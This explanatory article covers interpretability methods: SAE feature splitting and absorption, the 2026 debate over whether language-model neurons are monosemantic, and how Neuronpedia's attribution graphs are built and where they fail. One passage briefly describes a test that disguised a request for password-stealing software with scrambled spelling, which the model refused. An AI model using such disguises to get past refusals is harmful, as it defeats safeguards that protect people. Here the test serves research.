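Agreement between training runs also depends on how researchers train the SAE and measure the match. Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that this agreement should be a standard test of SAE quality. With well-chosen settings, their top-k SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. An average can be high even when many features match poorly, so this doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, but it suggests that some of the instability is avoidable.

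### How features divide and swallow concepts

The size of an SAE affects which concepts get a page of their own. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature in a small SAE can split into several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 features had three. One fired on the letters in such strings, another on the digits, and another on strings that decode to ordinary text. None of the three is wrong, but the number of base64 features a visitor finds depends on the SAE.

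Feature splitting also doesn't end at a smallest unit. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and fame. The co-authors included Joseph Bloom, who trained the SAE behind Neuronpedia's cat feature, and Curt Tigges and Neel Nanda, who have since taken different positions on neurons.

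Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "cat" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and a passage about a cat activates both with strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds this activation exactly, and its feature activations add up to 2. A second SAE could point its cat feature halfway between the two directions. That feature can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the animal feature does not need to fire. Both SAEs are equally accurate, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" feature fires on dogs, horses and whales but not on cats.

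In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a Gemma 2 2B feature that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also carries the information about its first letter. The page for a feature like this would look sound, since its top examples would all begin with S and its label would fit them. A student who typed "short" into the test box could not tell whether the model had failed to represent the first letter or the SAE had captured it in another feature.

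Newer SAEs can reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation from a small group of features alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full set. In the invented example, suppose the small group contains the animal feature but not the cat feature. If the animal feature doesn't fire on a passage about a cat, the squared error for that group is 2. If it fires, the error falls to 1, so training pushes it to fire on cats too. Google used this method for Gemma Scope 2, so some of Neuronpedia's newer pages should have less absorption than the older ones. However, someone still has to choose the group sizes, which determine which concepts count as general.

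Having so many features also makes false discoveries easy. Suppose a student looks for a lying feature by comparing how all 16,384 features in an SAE respond to true and false statements. If the student keeps every feature with a difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, about 819 useless features will pass. Testing those again on fresh statements would leave about 41, and another round would leave two. Few visitors who find a promising feature by searching retest it even once.

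### Back to the model's own neurons

Neurons avoid these problems, since nobody has to train a tool to find them, choose how many there are or worry that another run would find different ones. The field stopped using neurons as the unit of study because so many looked polysemantic, and in 2026 the standard view was still that many are. In January, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) started from "widespread polysemanticity" in *NeuronScope* and proposed using a team of AI agents to describe such neurons. In September, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* told general readers that researchers had looked for a neuron that always fired when a model thought about cats, and had quickly learned that nothing like it existed.

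Arora and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a model mattered for its answers on particular tasks. They found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that a description of the model's behaviour needed about as few neurons as features. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. This weakened the practical argument that SAEs allow shorter descriptions, but it did not show whether each of those hundred neurons had a meaning that a person could state.

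In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons are clean units. He had helped establish the opposing view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and as the person who started OpenAI's 2023 project on labeling neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron

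Neuron 4e:55 is part of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The images that activate it most include cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Introductory texts used it as the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* explained that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron was not detecting something cats and cars have in common, but "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

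According to *Features*, an online teaching text, researchers considered whether the neuron might detect an abstract property common to the things that activated it, such as curvedness or sleekness. They rejected the idea because curved things such as snakes and ferrets did not activate it.

Cammarata says the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times reports that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This explanation fits the old result with snakes and ferrets, because the researchers had tested for curves, and a neuron that prefers points should not respond to them.

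These examples are better evidence than the original images because they include objects that are neither cats nor cars, and objects that the V-shape theory predicts won't activate the neuron. But they are still a list of examples, and the press accounts don't report how strongly each one activates the neuron. The cat legs are also less obviously V-shaped than the faces. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than that the neuron never had anything to do with cats and cars.

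The essay also questions the other standard example, a circuit in the same network. The 2020 paper showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. He and his co-authors showed only this one circuit of the kind, and he knows of no other published example.

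His broader explanation for messy neurons is what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Recursive generalization predicts that a chain of resemblances will link the patterns a neuron detects, whereas superposition predicts that they will be unrelated.

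The two explanations also imply different effects of size. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should look more tangled. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with architectural improvements that are now standard. By his account, all of them were broadly legible, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original network, but 99% to 100% were in an improved version with the same size and training data. He attributes the original result to design faults that overloaded the late layers and to weak tools that made those layers look worse.

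This is his best evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, because it tests the effect of changing the suspected cause. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from very different data.

### Counting clean neurons in language models

The figures that drew the most attention seem to show a leap from 1.7% of neurons to 90%, but they count different things:

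| Who counted | Model | What they counted | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A label that predicts over half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 count found 5,203 neurons with labels good enough to pass. A neuron could easily fail that test and still have one main meaning, because GPT-4 might have written a poor label, or the neuron might fire weakly on many loosely related texts that no short label predicts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay and the reactions to it in his newsletter, thezvi, also pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The first two rows do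 concern the same model. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference between them, and most of it must come from the better tools and the looser test.

In models like Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a list of numbers that stays the same for every text, so positive and negative activations change the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata calls a neuron's positive and negative ends poles and counts them separately. In his preliminary audit, 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

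Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share of units that count as clean. A neuron with one job at the positive end and an unrelated job at the negative end counts as two clean poles, although a visitor who looked it up by number would see one neuron with two jobs. If the two ends were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that about 81% of neurons had one main job at each end.

According to a long footnote in the essay, the overall score is imprecise. It depends on the layer, how weak an activation the auditor includes, and what counts as one thing. One neuron's strong activations concern Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures closer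 to 97%. He had removed the overall score from the essay at one point, but early readers felt lost without even a rough number.

Auditors can also make a neuron look messier than it is. The audit's tool used only the text before a token, so it listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some web addresses written in base64 and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words. This is persuasive because the decoding could easily have turned up something else.

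In other cases, the answer depends on what "one thing" means. It makes sense to call "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" one family when explaining how a neuron came to respond to all three. But someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". Cammarata says that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since they are similar within the network. A sceptic could call the same neuron polysemantic, and the disagreement would be more about the word than the facts.

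A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues Cammarata's side with an example from physics. An observer notices a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is entropy, a single concept that the observer hasn't learned.

### Tests of what neurons do

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), was published on 10 November. It studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. To rely less on judgements about resemblance, the researchers classify a neuron by its role in the model's computation, based on which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

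They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 would rise to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct token would fall by about 6%. So the weak activations that complicate audits seem to matter little for average performance, though a behaviour that is rare in the test text could depend on them without changing the average much.

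They then sorted each neuron's firings into modes, groups of firings that play the same part in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. Some had more, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easy version of the test, since random text rarely matches even a description that is too broad.

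The other two tests of the descriptions were harder. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired, at least where the neuron fires strongly. In the other, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The repair test is particularly useful because a description scores well only if it is right about when a neuron fires and roughly how strongly.

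Two weeks later, a group at Anthropic, the company that had done the most to popularise SAEs, reached a similar view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or less of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron in their study, from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, adds "John" both when the model answers a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks as muddled as the cat-and-car neuron once did if judged by the texts that activate it, but what it adds has a single, simple effect. An earlier automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

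The 1% figure comes from a narrower test than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that pushes towards one concept in some texts and a different concept in others would pass this test, because it never contributes both at once. A neuron always adds the same vector or its opposite, so its output is bound to be somewhat consistent. Shone and Dunlap still had to show that people can read that vector as a concept.

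In their companion piece on safety uses, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons can therefore be useful without further training, whether or not they are clean units.

### The critics

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

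He also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. This objection would hold even if every neuron had one meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers would have to understand how neurons combine, and there are far more combinations than neurons. The companion paper begins to address this by tracing circuits, but only one neuron at a time.

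Cammarata's argument is more cautious on this point than some of the reactions to it. He maintains that networks use one learning principle, that studying them directly goes better than people expect, and that each explanation makes the next one easier to find. He calls his final suggestion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. A post that Mowshowitz quotes says that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called it merely fine. Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He thinks most readers now accept that more neurons have a central concept than they had believed, but he expects people to directly challenge the claim that this holds everywhere.

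*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the methods apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures. It also points out that the field began because researchers wanted to anticipate behaviour that nobody had yet observed. A neuron's description comes from the text chosen to run through the model, and a rare mode, like the Colorado neuron's tornadoes, is easy to miss in a smaller or narrower collection.

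The essay has not been peer reviewed, as the visiting professor Steven Boykey Sidley has pointed out, and it describes the language-model audit as preliminary. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but the companion paper's main results come from a far smaller model. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim that people can read neural networks, and IBTimes UK reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's work eases this concern because Anthropic is a competitor, though it also published the work on its own site.

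### What one grid of images could hide

For six years, a grid of images persuaded people that the cat-and-car neuron responded to unrelated things. Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours, and says he had seen the grid hundreds of times, before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing it might show. The images and the neuron's response to them were genuine, but viewers naturally sort pictures by the objects in them, and captions told newcomers that these objects had nothing in common.

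Cammarata now asks himself how he would describe a neuron if he could not use nouns. He says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share, and that to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. Visitors to pages for language features can make a similar mistake, because they tend to read the highlighted passages for their topic. The "John" neuron's passages concern computer security and the Bible, and neither topic helps explain what the neuron does.

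A display can also make things look tidier than they are. Someone determined to find one theme in a set of examples will usually find one, since almost any two things share some property. The V shape is more credible than such a theme because it correctly predicted that the neuron would respond to pool tables but not to snail shells. Placing a few images that failed to activate the neuron next to the cats and cars might have revealed the V in 2020. Cammarata has put his retrained InceptionV1 online for anyone to browse, and Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons with its companion paper. Both sites come from people who believe that neurons are clean, so visitors should look hard for exceptions.

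## What an attribution graph shows and omits

A feature page describes one unit, but a model's answer depends on many units acting together. An attribution graph maps how these units influence one another and the output for a single prompt. Neuronpedia draws these graphs with a tool called the circuit tracer. After some tidying by hand, a graph can look like a flow chart of reasoning, in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

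Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build a graph, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a free version, which two Anthropic research fellows wrote and Decode Research built into Neuronpedia.

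### A stand-in for the MLP layers

The method relies on transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE receives a layer's activations and rebuilds the same activations. A transcoder receives what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it imitates the layer's computation:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the residual stream entering the MLP, a is the list of feature activations and ŷ is the predicted output. As with an SAE, training rewards accuracy and penalises having many active features.

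Neurons inside an MLP respond nonlinearly to their inputs, so doubling an input doesn't always double the output, and it is hard to measure how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one. A transcoder makes this easier because each active feature adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to the predicted output. Software can follow that direction to any later feature and measure how much it contributed.

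Anthropic's papers use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature in layer 5, for example, helps predict the MLP outputs of layer 5 and every later layer. Neuronpedia's first graphs used simpler per-layer transcoders, in which each feature helps predict only its own layer's output. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research reported this in an August 2025 review of the method.

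The replacement model is the original model with every MLP swapped for its transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues built one from an 18-layer research model and tested it on short passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same token half the time. That is too unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so the software makes a new copy of the replacement model for each prompt, with two adjustments.

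The software measures the transcoders' error at each layer and token and adds it back as an error node. It also records the original model's attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token draws on every earlier token, and holds them fixed along with some scaling factors.

After these adjustments, the copy's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. The software has added back whatever the transcoders missed, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated curve at one point but becomes less accurate farther from that point.

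### Edges, errors and pruning

A graph has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributed to another. For an edge from feature s to feature t, the software calculates

edge = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the effect that one unit of s has on t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its input, and the feature fires if this total is above its threshold.

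Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.8 from an error node, which nobody can interpret. Its total input is 4.0, of which 50% comes from the Texas feature, 30% from the capitals feature and 20% from the error node.

Small errors at each step can become large over a whole graph. Suppose also that the score for "Austin" gets 60% of its input from the feature above, 20% straight from the token "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. The Texas feature gets 80% of its input from "Dallas" and 20% from an error node, while the capitals feature gets 90% from the token "capital" and 10% from an error node. Multiplying the shares along each route and adding the results gives the part of the answer that starts at an error node:

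0.2 + (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.40

In this example, no step is more than 20% unexplained, but 40% of the influence that reaches the answer is unexplained. Real graphs can be similar. For one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with per-layer ones. In both cases, the rest came from error nodes.

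A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the software prunes it. It calculates each node's influence on the answer by multiplying along routes, as above. In the example, the influence of the Texas feature is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The software ranks the nodes and keeps the most influential ones until they account for about 80% of the total, then trims the edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary.

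The choice changes the picture a great deal. The researchers pruned the graph for one made-up acronym at four settings. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Visitors to Neuronpedia can adjust how much a graph is pruned. A student who changes this setting will see that a graph has no single natural size, as nodes appear and disappear.

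### The Dallas graph

The standard example is a prompt that breaks off just before it names the capital of Dallas's home state. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or similar sentences may have been so common in its training data that it learned to go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

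Anthropic's replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The prompt, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, has roughly ten tokens, so over 2,000 features were probably active. The published diagram reduces these to a few boxes. One route runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". A third runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

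People and software share the work of getting from thousands of features to a few boxes:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the prompt | A person |
| Finding active features and error nodes | Software |
| Calculating the edges | Software |
| Pruning | Software, with a threshold that a person set |
| Naming the features | A language model on Neuronpedia; researchers, in Anthropic's papers |
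| Choosing features for the diagram and merging them into boxes | A person |
| Adding up the edges between boxes | Software |

The merged boxes are called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Their reason for merging is sensible, since three features in the acronym graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

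Merging features also hides differences between them. One feature in the Texas group fires on text about the state's law and government, which has nothing to do with this question. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers put a feature in the Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They say they include such polysemantic features when one of the meanings fits the prompt. So a box labeled "Texas" is a researcher's summary of several features, and no single unit in the model corresponds to it. On Neuronpedia, the names that appear when a visitor points at a node are generated automatically and have the usual faults of such labels.

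### Testing the path

The edges describe a copy of the model, so researchers test them by changing features in the original. If the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, suppressing the Texas features should make it name the wrong capital. If it relies only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the answer should stay the same.

Lin (2025) ran this test in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, using steering controls that Neuronpedia had just added to its graph page. When he suppressed a Texas group, the model named Albany, the capital of New York. When he suppressed a "capital" group, it answered "Texas". When he added a California feature that was not in the graph, the answer became Sacramento. Lin called the results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof.

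Lindsey and colleagues had found the same pattern in Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features produced answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they activated these in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

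The Sacramento result is the most convincing because it tests a prediction of a specific wrong answer. A model damaged by suppressing a feature might output almost anything, but it would be unlikely to output California's capital by chance.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct edge, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, is almost certain to pass the test because the test applies much the same fixed weights that the software used to draw the edge, with attention still frozen. Only the indirect effects, such as the change in the final answer, could easily have turned out differently. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their features before measuring the results, so they could not adjust the groups to fit them.

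Setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. A strongly negative Texas feature goes beyond removing Texas and may directly make "Austin" less likely, so it could change the answer even if the model normally relies mostly on the shortcut. The experiments therefore show that the model can use a Texas step and probably does, but they don't show how much of the answer depends on it.

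### Where graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases are a biased sample made up of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's default public graphs include the ones from this paper, so newcomers start with successful cases.

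At the same rate, about five students in a class of 20 would get a graph worth discussing if each typed a different prompt. The number could well be lower, because Anthropic's researchers had practice and a better transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes but needs an hour or two to get the overall picture.

The most basic gap in an attribution graph comes from freezing the attention patterns. The graph records what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting part, which is that the model found the earlier "Sally" by looking for the word that had followed "Aunt" before.

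The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. The correct option, 1945, is labeled B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. The researchers found features that seem to mark the correct option, but only by looking outside the graph. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

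The largest replacement model for Haiku has an average reconstruction error of 21.7% on the MLP outputs. The errors are larger on unusual text. In one test, the researchers used scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

**Inactive features.** Graphs include only active features, although an inactive one may explain the answer. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. If the model invents facts about an unfamiliar person, it may do so because these features were inactive when they should have been active. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin",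 a comparison that a student looking at a single graph doesn't have.

Features can be too narrow to cover every case of a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all of them. A box labeled "say during" would therefore contain different features for different prompts, so seeing that box in two graphs doesn't show that the model did the same thing both times.

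### Does the copy work like the original?

Even transcoders that reproduce a model's outputs perfectly could compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". In a graph made with per-layer transcoders, one path runs through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the per-layer graph does. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is the less accurate of the two.

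In one of several tests, the researchers switched off features one at a time in 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with those predicted by the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores put the effects in exactly the right order. A graph is therefore a good way to choose which features to test.

Researchers also made the same changes to the copy and the original model. One layer later, the two models had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. The test therefore gives the least support to claims about long chains, which are usually the most interesting claims in a graph.

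### Checking against a known answer

An attribution graph is easiest to judge when researchers already know how the model does the task, as with year completion in GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any number above 11 is a sensible ending. They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, whatever the starting year is.

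Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on the same task. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, made a graph for the 1711 sentence and picked out the features with the most influence on the most likely answers. For about 100 starting years, it then measured how each feature affected the scores of possible end years.

The graph led quickly to relevant features, without the custom experiments that the 2023 study had needed. Many of them favoured larger numbers. But they looked much less like a general rule:

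- The feature with the strongest link to the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790.
- Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11.
- One, which ranked 14th of 137 in influence, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- One promoted even numbers after odd ones. Its top examples included the "and" in "pros and cons", and the team thinks it may represent opposites in general.

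The top examples sometimes did not match the measured effects. The feature that affected only 11 fired before many different numbers under 30 in its top examples, so a label based on those examples would have misrepresented its role.

Goodfire says its results support the method's ability to find interesting structure, but that the picture is "somewhat less clean" than the known mechanism. It suspects that choosing features from a single prompt let in distractions. Another possible cause is that the penalty on active features split a general rule into special cases, since a feature that fires only for 1711 adds nothing to the penalty on other sentences. Someone who had seen only the graph would probably have described GPT-2 as using a collection of tricks, and would have missed the rule that earlier analysis of its neurons had found.

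### The joint review

The August 2025 review reports several other reimplementations. On Gemma 2 2B, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, again with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In a small Llama model, Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features that track where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued the ambiguous fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the start of the next clause.

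These results make it unlikely that the Dallas path is a quirk of Anthropic's software or of one model. They are not fully independent, though, because the method's inventors co-wrote the review and Hanna co-wrote the open version of the tool.

The reviewers added two limits that they found especially important in later work, one of which is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Graphs of the same sums show separate features for particular combinations of digits, as if the model had a lookup table. Both descriptions can predict the right total, but a student who has seen only the graph would know only the lookup-table description.

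An attribution graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Similarly, the Dallas graph doesn't show how a model stores facts about capitals. Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint review that error nodes often completely hide the important part of a graph.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia could trace circuits in Google's Gemma 3 models. As of the same release, the underlying software can work with any model in Transformers, a widely used open-source library, once someone writes a short mapping for that model. The release also added dozens of tests that check whether the software computes edges and interventions as intended.

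Students can now see whether a circuit in one model also appears in a newer one. But according to its PyPI listing, the *circuit-tracer* software needs transcoders already trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Most schools and universities will therefore be limited to models for which a large laboratory has published transcoders. Software tests also can't show whether the copy works like the original.

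Attention is still the main gap. By August 2025, researchers had proposed graphs that account for attention, but according to the joint review, nobody had yet reproduced this on open models. The January 2026 announcement doesn't mention it. In June 2026, Neuronpedia added a viewer that shows which text an attention head responds to. This might help a student guess why the model repeated "Sally", but only a graph that includes attention could show which features made the head attend to that text.

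Returning to neurons could help more with the other problems. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that graphs can use neurons instead of transcoder features, though neurons did worse on all their measures at the time. Tigges and colleagues have since shown that one large model works almost as well without its weak neuron activations. A graph of the remaining neurons would use the model's own units, so it would depend less on a copy of the model. It would still describe only one prompt and, unless researchers also solved the attention problem, would not show why information moved.

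### What a student may infer

A student can reasonably conclude from the Dallas diagram that features related to Texas were active, that they contributed to "Austin" in the copy, and that the original model probably uses a Texas step too. Without the interventions, the last conclusion would be only a plausible guess.

The diagram doesn't show that this was the only route, because the same graph contains a shortcut. It also doesn't show that the model handles Oakland or Copenhagen in the same way. A missing box means very little, since the relevant step could be in the attention patterns, an error node, a silent feature or a node the software pruned. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss an important computation, so finding nothing suspicious in a graph is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

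Defenders of the method reply that nobody should read a graph as a finished explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call graphs hypotheses and their case studies "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism occurs in some cases but not necessarily in all of them. They argue that the hardest part of studying a model is often thinking of the right hypothesis, and that a graph can suggest one nobody would have guessed. Anthropic says that graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Visitors can also test a graph on the page that displays it.

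This answer is good for researchers and fair for students who use the steering controls. It is weaker for someone who opens a finished graph through a shared link. In announcing the circuit tracer, Lin called graphs a way to "visualize and trace the internal reasoning of a model", without the word "partially". A graph's boxes and arrows also look the same whether or not anyone has tested them. Marking which arrows had passed a test would help.

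The Dallas example may also make the method seem better than it is. Most people would guess the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin without seeing a graph, so the diagram confirms what they already believed. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they did not record their guesses in advance or run a blind comparison.

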